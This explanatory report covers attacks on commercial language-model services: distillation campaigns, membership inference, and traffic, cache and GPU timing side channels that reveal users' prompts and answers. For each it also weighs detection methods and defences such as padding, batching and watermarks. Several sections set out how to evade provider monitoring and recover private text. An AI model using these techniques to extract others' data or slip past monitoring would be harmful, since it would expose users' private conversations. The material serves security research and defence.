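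Some of the queries came from people who were not trying to copy a model. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days. The customers thought they were using Moonshot's model, and Moonshot saved at least some of the answers for training. Another company, SenseTime, bought transcripts from data vendors, who had obtained them from intermediaries that resell access to Claude. A buyer of transcripts sends the model nothing, like the person who solved the logistic regression from another customer's log, so Anthropic's records of those exchanges contain only genuine questions from real users.

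### Was this record in the training data?

Membership inference can take far fewer queries. The attacker needs the model's loss on the record, which they can compute if the API returns the probability of each token. Models tend to have a lower loss on records they trained on. But a low loss by itself is weak evidence that the model trained on a record, because some texts, such as a standard legal disclaimer, are easy for any model to predict.

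The attacker therefore compares two explanations for the observed loss by computing a *likelihood ratio*:

Λ = p(ℓ | the record was in the training data) / p(ℓ | it was not)

In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2022) estimate the two probabilities with *reference models*. The attacker trains many models on similar data, some with the record and some without, and measures each model's loss on the record. The losses form two bell curves, one for each group. The attacker then queries the real model and checks which curve better fits its loss on the record.

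Suppose the losses average 1.0 for models that trained on the record and 2.0 for models that didn't, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both groups. The real model's loss is 1.2. Then

Λ = e^(−0.2² / 0.5) / e^(−0.8² / 0.5) = e^1.2 ≈ 3.3

The observed loss is 3.3 times as likely if the record was in the training data as if it was not. The attacker's confidence should also depend on how likely membership was beforehand, for the same reason that most alerts are false when attacks are rare.

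If the two curves are accurate, no other test based on the loss identifies more members at the same false-positive rate. However, the total variation limit applies to attackers as well as defenders, and the distance between the curves in this example is 0.68.

The curves usually overlap much more for large language models, since their training programs often process a document only once among billions of others. If the averages were 2.95 and 3.00, with the same standard deviation of 0.5, the distance would be only 0.04, and the best possible test would be barely better than guessing.

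Hayes and colleagues (2025) tested the likelihood-ratio attack at larger scale in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained models with 10 million to 1 billion weights, using reference models trained on over 20 billion tokens of web text. The attack did better than chance, but in realistic settings it scored below 0.7, where guessing scores 0.5. Many of its decisions about individual documents were so sensitive to the randomness of training that they were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips.

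Some earlier papers reported much better results on language models, often because their test data was flawed. Their non-members came from texts written after the model's training had ended, so a test could succeed by recognising recent words, which reveal a text's age instead of its membership. In *SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere*, Meeus and colleagues (2025) showed that a simple classifier could separate members from non-members by vocabulary, without consulting the model.

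Testing many documents together is more promising for the attacker. Suppose a publisher wants to know whether a model trained on its archive of 1,000 articles, and either all or none of the articles were in the data. If the articles' losses are independent and follow the nearly overlapping curves above, the distance between the two cases grows from 0.04 for one article to 0.89 for the average of all 1,000. The publisher has to send 1,000 queries to compute that average.

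### What the provider's logs can show

A single membership query is nearly undetectable in the request logs. The attacker does the heavy computation, training the reference models, on their own computers. The provider receives only one request containing a document, which is what customers send all the time. A monitor might detect somebody who tests thousands of medical records in a row, but not somebody who tests one. The three queries that solve the small logistic regression would be just as hard to detect.

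Distillation leaves far more evidence in total, but the amount per account can be small. If 25,000 accounts shared the 28.8 million exchanges of the spring campaign equally over 45 days, each had about 26 a day, which a moderately busy person could easily send. Moonshot relayed requests through 5,380 accounts, which averaged fewer than six requests each per day in the ten days that Anthropic described. At the peak of Alibaba's campaign, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million requests a day, or roughly 850 each, which is a lot for a person but not for an automated coding tool.

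Attackers can weaken the signal further by mixing in innocent traffic. In one case that Anthropic describes, a reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and combined distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. If P is the distribution of ordinary requests, Q that of distillation requests, and α the share of distillation in an account's traffic, then each request the account sends has the distribution (1 − α)P + αQ, whose distance from ordinary traffic is

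α · TV(P, Q)

When the distance between pure distillation and ordinary use is 0.6, an account that uses 10% of its requests for distillation differs from ordinary customers by only 0.06 per request. The provider needs many more requests to reach the same confidence about that account.

A provider can pool accounts that belong together. Splitting a campaign over thousands of accounts hides its volume but creates new evidence, because someone has to register, pay for and coordinate the accounts. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance, and for heavy use relative to the price of a subscription. They also advise companies to compare records with each other, since attackers spread their traffic over several providers and resellers so that no single one sees all of it.

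The published figures don't give a detection rate, because they include only campaigns that were found. Finding a campaign doesn't necessarily end it. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. 新智元 reports that OpenAI bans thousands to tens of thousands of accounts in some weeks. Attackers keep the answers they have collected, so early detection is much more valuable than late detection.

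### Limiting queries and answers

A rate limit forces an attacker to use more accounts. Collecting N answers in T days, at no more than r per account per day, takes

N / (r · T) accounts

Collecting 28.8 million answers in 45 days takes 640 accounts if each is limited to 1,000 answers a day, 6,400 if the limit is 100, and 64,000 if it is 10. The operators of that campaign had about 25,000 accounts, so only a limit below 26 answers a day would have restricted them on average. Many paying customers would exceed that in a morning. Making accounts harder to obtain may work better. Anthropic now sometimes requires users to verify their identity when it detects signs of abuse, which inconveniences fewer people than a low limit for everyone.

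Giving less detailed answers protects a model to varying degrees. If the two-feature model rounded its probabilities to one decimal place, the three answers would be 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4. The attacker would calculate weights of 1.79 and −0.81 and a bias of 0.41, which already make a fairly accurate copy, and could improve it with further queries. Returning only labels increases the number of queries needed much more than rounding does, but it also deprives honest customers of the confidence scores. A doctor, for example, may want to treat a diagnosis with a probability of 0.51 differently from one at 0.99.

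For language models, the most valuable detail is the reasoning trace. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against the later GPT-6.2 Astra. But attackers can try many methods and reuse the ones that work. Anthropic saw one laboratory send over 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique. At a success rate of 0.2%, that many attempts would produce about 24 successes.

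O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need to see it. When a model works on a long task by itself, the first sign that something has gone wrong often appears in its reasoning, so a customer who can't read it may find out only after the model has done damage.

Providers can also make their answers less useful for training a copy. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested a service that gives a wrong answer at random with a small fixed probability. The cost of copying most linear classifiers rose from $0.09 to $3.65, which is still too low to deter attackers, and honest customers received wrong answers too. Another defence changed its answers depending on which inputs the customer chose. It worked better against attackers who select their queries, but an ordinary learning algorithm that doesn't select them could still copy the model. Chandrasekaran and colleagues suspect that a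 provider may have to give up some accuracy to prevent extraction.

The government advisory recommends subtly altering the answers only for suspected distillers. This spares most customers, but anyone the provider suspects by mistake gets worse answers without knowing it. The advisory also says the Chinese companies run quality checks to detect such countermeasures.

*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) offers a way to avoid the loss of accuracy. A language model rewrites the reasoning before the customer sees it, keeping the answer correct and the text coherent but making it worse training material. In the experiments, students learned much less from the rewritten traces, and the teacher's own performance stayed the same or improved. *The Distillation Game* gives reason for caution about such results. Researchers usually test a defence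 on students that train on whatever they receive, but students that adapted to the defence recovered substantially more of the teacher's ability on two sets of mathematics problems.

A *watermark* can help to prove copying, though it doesn't prevent it. The provider gives its answers a slight statistical bias, which a student model learns by training on them. Suppose ordinary models choose the first of two equivalent phrases half the time, while the provider's answers favour it enough that a student uses it 60% of the time. In 1,000 test prompts, a model that hadn't trained on those answers would choose it about 500 times, with a standard deviation of 16. A count of 600 is more than six standard deviations above that, which almost never happens by chance. Earlier watermarks of this type caused enough false alarms that a copier could plausibly deny copying. The watermark in the trace-rewriting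 paper was reliably detectable with essentially no false alarms.

The provider has to query the suspected copy to run the test, so it can't check a model that a company uses only internally. An attacker may also weaken the watermark by rewording the answers before training on them. Zhipu used Claude to clean up the reasoning it had collected, although Anthropic doesn't say that Zhipu did this because of watermarks.

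## Reading encrypted chatbot traffic from packet sizes and timing

A passive observer records the encrypted messages between a chatbot user's computer and the provider's servers. The observer might run a café's Wi-Fi or work for an internet provider or a government. They can often work out the topic of the conversation and sometimes much of what the chatbot wrote.

### Why encryption leaves the length visible

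Chatbots encrypt their traffic with TLS (Transport Layer Security), the standard protocol for secure web pages. The ciphers that TLS commonly uses turn each byte of text into one byte of ciphertext, so

size of ciphertext = size of text + C

where C is a fixed overhead. An observer without the key can't read the text but can count its bytes. This is the leak of message lengths that Voydock and Kent described in 1983.

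The length of a whole answer reveals little by itself. Streaming leaks much more, because each token often travels in its own message. If the overhead is 100 bytes, packets of 103, 105 and 102 bytes contain pieces of text with 3, 5 and 2 characters. Some services repeat the whole answer so far in every message. The same three pieces would then arrive in packets of 103, 108 and 110 bytes, and an observer would find the lengths from the differences.

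Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* gives an example from real traffic in which an answer about Portugal begins with a 95-byte packet for "Port" and a 93-byte packet for "ug". This implies an overhead of 91 bytes per packet.

Timing also leaks information about what the model is writing. Many services speed up generation by guessing several tokens ahead and checking them together, so predictable text arrives in larger bursts than unpredictable text.

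### Reconstructing answers from token lengths

A list of lengths fits many different sentences. *What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "She has a ___ and a ___", where the missing nouns have four and five letters. English has at least 880 four-letter nouns and 905 five-letter nouns, so nearly 800,000 grammatical sentences fit.

The researchers narrowed the choice by training a language model to translate token lengths into text, much as other models translate French into English. In one example, the chatbot writes "I need more details about your rash." The token lengths are 1, 5, 5, 8, 6, 5, 5 and 1, because a token usually includes the space before the word. The attack reconstructs the sentence with "some" in place of "more". Both versions have the same token lengths, and the observer learns about the rash from either one.

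Weiss and colleagues took their training data from a public collection of about 570,000 GPT-4 answers. Chatbots reuse stock phrases, especially at the start of an answer, so the team trained one model for opening sentences and another for later ones. The second model also received the reconstructed preceding sentence as context.

In a test on 10,000 answers, the attack succeeded on 53% of opening sentences. It reconstructed 27% very closely and about 13% exactly. It succeeded on 38% of whole answers, and only about 1% of those were perfect.

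"Success" meant a similarity score above 0.5. The researchers chose this threshold after asking 100 people whether various reconstructions captured the content or topic of the original. The standard is lenient. For example, the attack reconstructed a sentence about foods that help with mental focus as one about foods that help with weight loss, and this counted as a success with a score of 0.53. An observer would learn that the user had asked about diet but would be wrong about the reason.

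The attack also depended on knowing how the chatbot writes and what people ask it. The success rate on opening sentences fell from 53% to 28% for topics unlike those in the training data, and to 5% when the researchers trained their model on ordinary web text instead of chatbot answers. In live traffic, the rate was 38% for ChatGPT in a browser and 41% for Microsoft's Copilot when the services were not grouping tokens. It was 18% for OpenAI's API, which sent tokens in pairs.

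When Cloudflare tried the attack on other answers and models, its accuracy "varied immensely". A fluent reconstruction that is entirely wrong looks as convincing as a correct one, and the company noted that an attacker has no way of checking it against the original.

### Recognising a topic

An observer doesn't need to reconstruct any text to find out whether someone is discussing a particular subject. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) trained classifiers to recognise one topic, the legality of money laundering, from packet sizes and the intervals between packets. They used a language model to help write 100 versions of a question on this topic, and put each one to the chatbot 100 times. For comparison, they asked up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora once each. They repeated this with 28 models from the main providers, and tested the classifiers on versions of the target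 question that had not appeared in training.

McDonald and Bar Or scored classifiers by averaging *precision* (the share of alarms that are correct) over all levels of *recall* (the true-positive rate). Guessing would score about 50%. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models, including several from OpenAI, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI. Scores for Google's Gemini models were 82–84%, and the lowest score was 71%, for one of Amazon's models. Packet sizes were usually much more informative than timing.

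Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, tested broader categories, such as code generation and summarisation. They recorded 60,000 conversations with ten open-weight models on their own server. Using only the response traffic, a classifier picked the right category from six options 67% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. Another classifier was 98% accurate at identifying which of the ten models was answering.

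The study also covered teams of AI agents that work on a task together by calling a language model repeatedly. About 85% of the time, the classifier correctly identified which of ten kinds of task a team was doing. Given only one agent's traffic, it was right 67–78% of the time, depending on how the agents were organised.

The observer in these experiments had the advantage of knowing all the possible answers in advance and exactly where each conversation began and ended. Each prompt category also consisted of only ten prompts, although the test prompts were always new to the classifier. Accuracy fell from 83% to 52% when a classifier trained on agents organised in one way was tested on agents organised in another.

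### When sensitive conversations are rare

On a real network, very few conversations concern any given sensitive topic, so most of the conversations a classifier flags can be false positives. Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 recorded conversations are about money laundering and the classifier flags 20 of them. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, only 2% of all the conversations it flags would be about money laundering, compared with 67% at a rate of 0.001%.

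McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to a setting with 10,000 ordinary conversations for every sensitive one. For 17 models, the projected precision was 100% at 20% recall. That would be enough for practical surveillance, but the test was too small to establish that precision.

For OpenAI's o1-mini, projected precision is 100% at a recall of 20% but only 10.5% at a recall of 50%. A single false alarm would cause this drop if the test contained about 2,300 ordinary conversations, a fifth of the number collected. That rate would produce about 430 false alarms per million conversations, compared with 50 correct ones.

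Finding no false alarms among 2,300 conversations is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3 in 2,300, or 0.13%. At that rate, the precision at 20% recall would be about 1.5%. To show that at least half the alarms were correct, the researchers would have needed roughly 150,000 ordinary conversations without a false alarm. They describe the figures as extrapolations and advise interpreting them conservatively.

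Even a precision of 1.5% could be useful to a government that has other ways to investigate. The attack would narrow a million conversations to about 1,300, of which 20 were about the topic. Several alarms for the same person would be stronger evidence than one, unless the person's ordinary conversations kept causing the same false alarm.

The test traffic differed from real use. The background questions were a random sample from Quora, on subjects such as rainbows, plant cells and coding bootcamps. The sample contained few questions like those of a compliance officer who asks about banking rules all day, which would probably be harder to distinguish from the target. Every conversation was a single question and answer, whereas real users ask follow-up questions and paste in documents. McDonald and Bar Or expect longer conversations to help the attacker by providing more data, but they did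 not test this. Their classifiers did improve with more training data, so a well-funded observer might do better than they did.

*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) considers using similar techniques to help companies find unauthorised AI agents on their own networks. It notes that a company needs a point on the network path where it can record traffic, and a trained classifier for each agent and provider. The result is only a probability and does not identify the person or program responsible.

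### Recovering whole conversations

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *NETECHO*, tried to recover both the chatbot's answer and the user's prompt, even though a prompt usually travels in one message and so reveals no token lengths. Their attacker has access to the same application as the victim, as a colleague might, and proceeds as follows:

1. The attacker sends the application thousands of typical prompts and stores each conversation with its packet pattern.
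2. The attacker records the victim's traffic and finds stored conversations with similar patterns.
3. A language model on the attacker's computer writes an answer that resembles those examples and fits the victim's token lengths.
4. Another model uses the examples and the reconstructed answer to guess the prompt. The attacker sends the guesses to the application, keeps those whose packet patterns are closest to the victim's, and repeats the process up to three times.

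The last step partly answers Cloudflare's objection that an attacker can't check a reconstruction. A guess that produces a very different packet pattern is probably wrong, although a similar pattern doesn't prove the guess is right.

The researchers tested six ways of running a chatbot on medical and legal conversations. They first measured how often a classifier could pick the correct topic from ten, using either burst sizes alone or burst sizes and text lengths. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in percent; guessing would score 10.

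| Service | Medical, bursts only | Medical, with lengths | Legal, bursts only | Legal, with lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's chatbot | 73.3 | 98.2 | 54.5 | 92.9 |
| DeepSeek's API | 72.6 | 93.7 | 53.8 | 88.7 |
| GPT-4o's API | 11.0 | 73.0 | 10.1 | 80.7 |
| A chatbot built on GPT | 11.2 | 92.0 | 10.5 | 89.2 |
| A chatbot on the researchers' server | 77.7 | 91.6 | 64.9 | 89.6 |
| An API on the researchers' server | 76.5 | 87.4 | 60.9 | 85.6 |

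The APIs leak less than the chatbots because they put several tokens in one packet, but an observer can often still count the tokens. For example, DeepSeek's API adds 264 bytes of overhead per token. A packet of 804 bytes therefore contains three tokens totalling 12 characters, since 804 − 3 × 264 = 12.

Zhang and colleagues report that they recovered an average of 95% of conversations. Like Weiss and colleagues, they counted a recovery as successful if it was at least 50% similar to the original, but they averaged the similarity over the prompt and the answer. On the medical data, this standard is too easy to meet to be a useful measure of the attack. The prompts all followed the same template, and the stored examples were 94% similar in meaning to the victim's prompts before any reconstruction began. The similarity of the answers started at 86%. An attacker who found the right topic and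 copied a stored example would usually have met the standard.

The legal data is a better test because its prompts contained separate contract clauses. For DeepSeek's chatbot, the character-by-character similarity of the answers rose from 0.42 for the stored examples to 0.90 for the reconstructions, so the attacker recovered much of the text. For GPT-4o's API, it rose only to 0.49. The prompts were much harder to recover. Their similarity in meaning rose from 0.47 to between 0.54 and 0.58, so the attacker learned roughly what kind of clause the victim had submitted but not its wording.

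Recovering 1,200 conversations cost about $55 in provider fees and took about 150 hours on the researchers' own graphics processors. In a larger test with 100 legal topics, some much more common than others, the classifier still named the right topic 92% of the time for the chatbot built on GPT and 80% for the API. But all the conversations came from specialised medical or legal applications, where the attacker knew in advance roughly what users would ask. A general chatbot covers far more topics, many of which would have no close match among the stored examples.

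### Why the provider cannot notice

A provider's logs contain the same request and answer whether or not someone recorded the packets in transit, so no detector that relies on these logs can do better than chance. A network's owner might discover a hidden tap or a fake Wi-Fi access point, but the provider usually has no access to that equipment.

For the same reason, Cloudflare's statement that it had seen no malicious use of the token-length attack is weak evidence that nobody had used it.

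Preparing an attack can leave traces, because the observer needs examples of the service's traffic. Zhang and colleagues' attacker queries the service to collect these examples and is passive only while recording the victim's traffic. The preparatory queries come from the attacker's own account and look like ordinary use. The later guesses are more distinctive because they resemble another customer's prompt, but each experiment needed fewer than 700 of these extra queries. To notice them, a provider would have to compare prompts between customers, and it would also have to distinguish an attacker from two colleagues working on the same document.

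Since the provider can't detect the recording, it can protect users only by making the traffic less informative.

### Defences and their costs

The simplest defence is to send the whole answer at once, which removes the sequence of token lengths. But users then have to wait for the model to finish, so most services prefer defences that allow streaming. The scores in the table come from McDonald and Bar Or's tests on GPT-4o mini, which was easy to attack and unusually hard to protect.

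| Defence | Main cost | Reported users | Attack score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Some extra bandwidth | Cloudflare, OpenAI, Microsoft | 97.5% to 92.9% |
| Grouping five tokens | Text appears in jumps | Google, Anthropic and Alibaba, with other group sizes | 98.2% to 94.8% |
| Dummy packets | Two to three times the traffic | None | 98.1% to 93.3% |
| Random delays or a constant rate | Slower text, and more bandwidth at a constant rate | None | Not tested |

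*Padding* adds meaningless characters to each message. Cloudflare introduced it in March 2024, after Weiss and colleagues reported the token-length attack. Suppose a service adds between 0 and 30 characters, with every number equally likely. In the earlier example, a three-character token then produces a packet of 103 to 133 bytes, and a five-character token produces one of 105 to 135. The total variation distance between the two distributions of packet size is 2/31, or about 0.06, so an eavesdropper learns almost nothing about a token from a single packet.

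Random padding does not change the number of packets or their timing. How much this matters depends on the service. Zhang and colleagues report that padding reduces the attacker's accuracy to about the level in the "bursts only" columns of their results, which is no better than guessing for GPT-4o but still 73% on medical topics for DeepSeek's chatbot. McDonald and Bar Or also found that the attack scored high in their balanced test despite padding, though they judged that the remaining leak was probably no longer a practical risk with current techniques.

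*Grouping*, or batching, puts several tokens in one packet, so the observer learns at most their combined length. If a model generates 50 tokens per second, sending them in groups of five updates the screen ten times per second, which most users would hardly notice. In simulations, groups of five removed most of the risk for most of the models tested, but GPT-4o mini was the main exception.

Grouping tokens protected real services less than the simulations suggest. Alibaba's models sent an average of 4.4 tokens per packet, and the attack still scored 99% against them. One Gemini model sent about 55 at a time, or roughly one update per second at the same speed, and the attack still scored 83.5%. McDonald and Bar Or suspect that providers group tokens to reduce the number of messages and screen updates, with privacy as a side effect.

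*Dummy packets* are fake messages mixed in with the real ones. They don't slow the text down, but many are needed to work. Zhang and colleagues found that adding one dummy for every five real packets lowered topic accuracy by only about two points on average. With one dummy for every real packet, accuracy fell to between 12% and 39%.

Random delays disguise the timing but slow the answer down and leave the packet sizes visible. Sending packets of equal size at a constant rate would hide both, but it would use much more bandwidth and slow the answer considerably. Hiding only one is not enough, because each kind of measurement can partly replace the other. When Pouryousef and colleagues removed the packet-size measurements from their data, the accuracy on prompt categories fell from 67% to 59%, and removing the timing measurements instead reduced it to 60%.

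### Who adopted them, and what remains exposed

Weiss and colleagues told the affected companies about the token-length attack in early 2024. Most fixed it within a month, but Perplexity, Writesonic, CKSource and Anthropic did not reply to repeated messages over six weeks. McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers about their topic attack in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI addressed it in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined to make changes or never answered. All the published results on the 28 models predate these fixes.

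OpenAI's API adds random characters to streamed messages by default, according to *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*, a page of its documentation for programmers. A developer who trusts the network can switch this protection off to save bandwidth, but the user's conversation then becomes easier to read if the network turns out to be unsafe.

According to Zhang and colleagues, the chatbots that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run themselves had the strongest protection because they grouped tokens and padded packets to several thousand bytes. The researchers considered this combination a full defence and did not attack it.

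Many people instead use chatbots that other companies have built on a provider's API, where the provider's padding or grouping of messages may protect only the connection to the company's server. That server extracts the text and commonly streams it to the user one token at a time, without padding, so someone on the user's Wi-Fi can again see the length of every token. This is why the classifier identified the right medical topic 92% of the time for the chatbot built on GPT, compared with 73% for the API underneath it. The company that runs the chatbot has to pad or group the messages it sends to users as well.

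## Timing shared caches and shared processors

An attacker who can't record a victim's network traffic may still learn about the victim just by timing their own work on a machine they both use. The victim's requests can make the attacker's faster if they share a cache, or slow the attacker's work down if they share a route to the computer's memory.

### The key-value cache

A language model processes the prompt before it writes anything. For each token, it computes a *key*, which helps determine whether the token is relevant to later ones, and a *value*, the information the token contributes if it is. Both depend only on that token and the ones before it. The key-value cache stores them so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for every word of the answer.

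Prompts that begin with the same words have the same keys and values up to the first difference, so a server can also reuse them between requests. *I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two users whose requests for help translating a sentence are identical except that one names English and the other French. The requests share everything before the name of the language. If one user starts with a different word, they share nothing. Sharing saves memory as well as time, because the cache takes up roughly a megabyte per token and can grow larger than the model itself. Many requests begin alike because chatbots and coding tools put the same long instructions before the user's text.

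Suppose a model needs 0.2 ms to process each token of a prompt. It then takes 200 ms to begin answering a 1,000-token prompt. If the cache already holds the first 900 tokens, the model processes only the other 100 and begins answering after 20 ms. A customer who sends a prompt for the first time and gets such a fast reply can conclude that somebody else recently sent the same opening. The gap is similar on real hardware. *Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) describes a test in which a model with 7 billion weights took 149.6 ms to begin answering a prompt with a 2,119-token opening, and 32.8 ms when the opening was in the cache.

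How recently a prompt must have been sent to still be in the cache depends on the provider. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists storage times of 5 to 10 minutes for OpenAI, 5 minutes for Anthropic, an hour by default for Google, and hours to days for DeepSeek.

### Recovering a prompt by repeated guesses

An attacker who knows how a prompt begins can try to guess the rest one word at a time, keeping each correct guess. Suppose the victim wrote "My doctor says I have diabetes" and the attacker knows everything except the last word. The attacker sends the sentence ending in "asthma", then "diabetes", then "migraine". The correct guess matches one more token in the cache, so its answer begins slightly sooner than the others.

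Guessing one token at a time makes the search feasible. With four candidates for each of eight tokens, there are 4⁸ = 65,536 possible sentences, but the attacker needs at most 4 × 8 = 32 guesses.

However, one cached token saves very little time. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (Song, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports a saving of about 0.045 ms for a model with 7 billion weights and 0.45 ms for one ten times as large. The attacker's guesses also enter the cache, so a wrong guess looks like a hit if the attacker tests it a second time.

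Song and colleagues overcame both problems on a server running SGLang, a widely used serving program, in their own local network. With one measurement per guess, they identified 88% of hits but mistook 10% of misses for hits. Taking ten measurements per guess improved these rates to 99% and 0.3%. They removed old guesses from the cache in about five seconds by filling it with 15 unrelated requests.

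The attack targeted a chatbot's hidden instructions, which the attacker could reload into the cache at any time by using the chatbot. An attacker can't do this with another person's private message, so measurements of it are much harder to repeat.

The attack used a second language model to suggest likely next tokens. It recovered tokens with a success rate of 89%, using an average of 111 requests per recovered token, but it rarely got far into a prompt. In the more successful half of the 200 prompts, it recovered an average of about 12 tokens per prompt and a maximum of 81. The main obstacle was the second model, so the attack would probably recover more tokens with a better one.

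Wu and colleagues found a signal that requires less precise timing. When several requests are waiting, SGLang can prioritize the one whose text overlaps most with the cache. Their attack, PromptPeek, sends guesses together and records the order in which the answers arrive. In simulated services, it recovered all or part of the user's input in 99% of cases when the attacker knew the surrounding template. With no background knowledge, its success rate was 95%. With a known template, 60 requests were enough to learn a person's gender, age, weight and height.

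Some servers share the cache only in blocks. vLLM, another popular serving program, uses blocks of 16 tokens by default, so an attacker has to guess 16 tokens correctly before seeing any difference in timing. With a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, there are about 10⁸³ possibilities. Addagada points out that this protects free text but not text that follows a template. If a bank's assistant always sends "Show transactions for account" followed by eight digits, only 10⁸ possibilities remain. Checking whether someone has just looked up one particular account takes a single request, whatever the block size.

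### Auditing commercial services

For *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), Gu, Li and colleagues tested 17 providers for shared caches in September and October 2024. They used two accounts of their own, a "victim" and an "attacker". The victim sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters between one and 25 times. The attacker then sent a prompt with the same first 95% and measured the time to the first token. For comparison, the attacker also timed completely new prompts.

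They took 250 timings of each kind, compared the share of replies in each group that had arrived by each moment, and recorded the largest gap. This gap cannot exceed the total variation distance, so a large gap proves that an attacker can tell hits from misses. They counted a difference as real only if chance would produce it less than once in 100 million tests. Even the largest tests cost less than $9 each.

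Gu and colleagues detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache among all their customers. These included OpenAI and Microsoft Azure, where the sharing affected a model that converts text into numbers for search. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared caches only within a customer's organisation, as documented. The researchers gave the providers at least 60 days' notice before publishing. At least five made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations, and OpenAI fixed its search model.

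The timings also revealed that the search model processes text in one direction, since reusing a shared opening works only in such a model. OpenAI had not disclosed this.

The audit shows that an attacker could test for a known text, but it does not show that one could recover an unknown text. The signal was reliable for prompts of about 1,000 tokens or more and disappeared as they became very short. Gu and colleagues could not reliably detect a single extra token over the internet and failed to extract a prompt. A negative result is also weak evidence that a service does not cache prompts, since the audit found no timing difference for DeepSeek even though its replies included the number of tokens taken from its cache.

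### Customers who share a reseller

Keeping each organisation's cache separate does not protect people who reach a model through a *relay*, a company that resells access to many providers' models. A relay may send all its customers' requests through one account, so the provider treats them as one organisation. In *KeyPooling*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested this with pairs of accounts they controlled. They used the cached-token count that providers report with each answer, which network delays can't affect, instead of measuring time.

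On OpenRouter, a large relay, one account could detect another's prompts for 12 of 28 popular models. One model showed no sharing on the route tested, and the other 15 were inconclusive or untested. On one route, sharing appeared in all five tests when customers used OpenRouter's account with the provider, and in none of five when each customer supplied a separate provider key.

Exact counts also make it easier to detect a single extra token. On one relay, Sun and colleagues recovered eight words in a row, choosing each from four candidates. To cancel out the effect of their own guesses, they sent the same guesses after a second opening that the victim had never used and compared the counts. The attack took 128 requests, and a control run without the victim took another 128.

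These were favourable conditions. With a dictionary of 2,048 words, the same procedure would take 98,370 requests, and some routes reported cached tokens only in blocks of 128. The researchers found no commercial service on which they could reliably extract arbitrary text.

A short request to a coding agent can be exposed even though providers often reuse only prompt openings of at least 1,024 tokens. Agents such as Claude Code and Cursor put thousands of tokens of publicly known instructions before the user's request, and an attacker can copy those instructions to reach the minimum.

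### Guessing ahead

*Speculative decoding* is a second source of timing differences. A small model or a lookup table guesses the next few tokens, and each step yields several tokens if the guesses are right but only one if the first guess is wrong. Streamed text therefore arrives in uneven bursts, such as 4, 1, 1 and then 3 tokens, and the same question tends to produce a similar pattern each time.

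In *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to recognise 50 medical questions from these patterns, which an eavesdropper can see in the sizes of encrypted packets. Across four versions of the technique, accuracy ranged from 78% to 100% when the model chose its words with little randomness, and from 24% to 99.6% with more randomness. Guessing would be right 2% of the time. When the attacker had to train on questions about common diseases instead of the real questions, the classifier identified the disease or symptoms only 20–40% of the time.

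Padding each token to the same length left the attack more than 50% accurate, because the number of tokens in a packet still affects its size. Padding every packet to one fixed size reduced accuracy by 98% but multiplied the data in each packet by 230.

Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, used the time between packets instead. On open-source systems, they identified the topic of a conversation, such as medical advice or programming, with over 90% precision. On ChatGPT and Claude, they could tell specific messages apart or infer the user's language. An active version of the attack recovered phone numbers and credit card numbers from messages on open-source systems. Wei and colleagues argue that packet sizes are a more robust signal than timing, which busy networks and servers disturb.

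The same technique can leak the provider's data, because some systems look up their proposals in a private collection of text. A user who writes suitable prompts and watches which proposals succeed can extract more than 25 tokens per second from that collection.

### A neighbour on another GPU

Cloud companies may rent the GPUs in one server to different customers. Each GPU has its own processor and memory but also uses the server's main memory, which the GPUs reach through a shared circuit called a memory controller. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether one customer could use this circuit to learn about a language model on another customer's GPU.

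The attacker runs an ordinary program with no special privileges, which repeatedly times reads of its own data from main memory. When the neighbouring model writes to main memory, the two compete for the memory controller and the reads take longer. In one test, the reads took about 6 nanoseconds longer than the usual 872, so the program combined many reads over half a second. It distinguished the model's active periods from idle ones with an *AUC* of 0.888. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen active period gets a higher score than a randomly chosen idle one, so guessing would give 0.5.

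A longer busy period means a longer answer. On a server with a stronger signal, lengths estimated this way ranked the answers almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.99, when the researchers set the answer lengths themselves. The correlation fell to 0.71–0.80 when the model could end its answers naturally.

These correlations apply only when the program correctly separates one request from the next. Across three models, the complete attack worked on six of nine newly started copies. On the other three, the program merged requests or split them into fragments.

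Answer length can reveal that a model refused a request, which suggests that the user asked for something prohibited. For one small model, the attack told refusals from answers with 95.5% accuracy, averaged over the two groups. It failed on Mistral-7B, which usually answered prohibited requests at full length.

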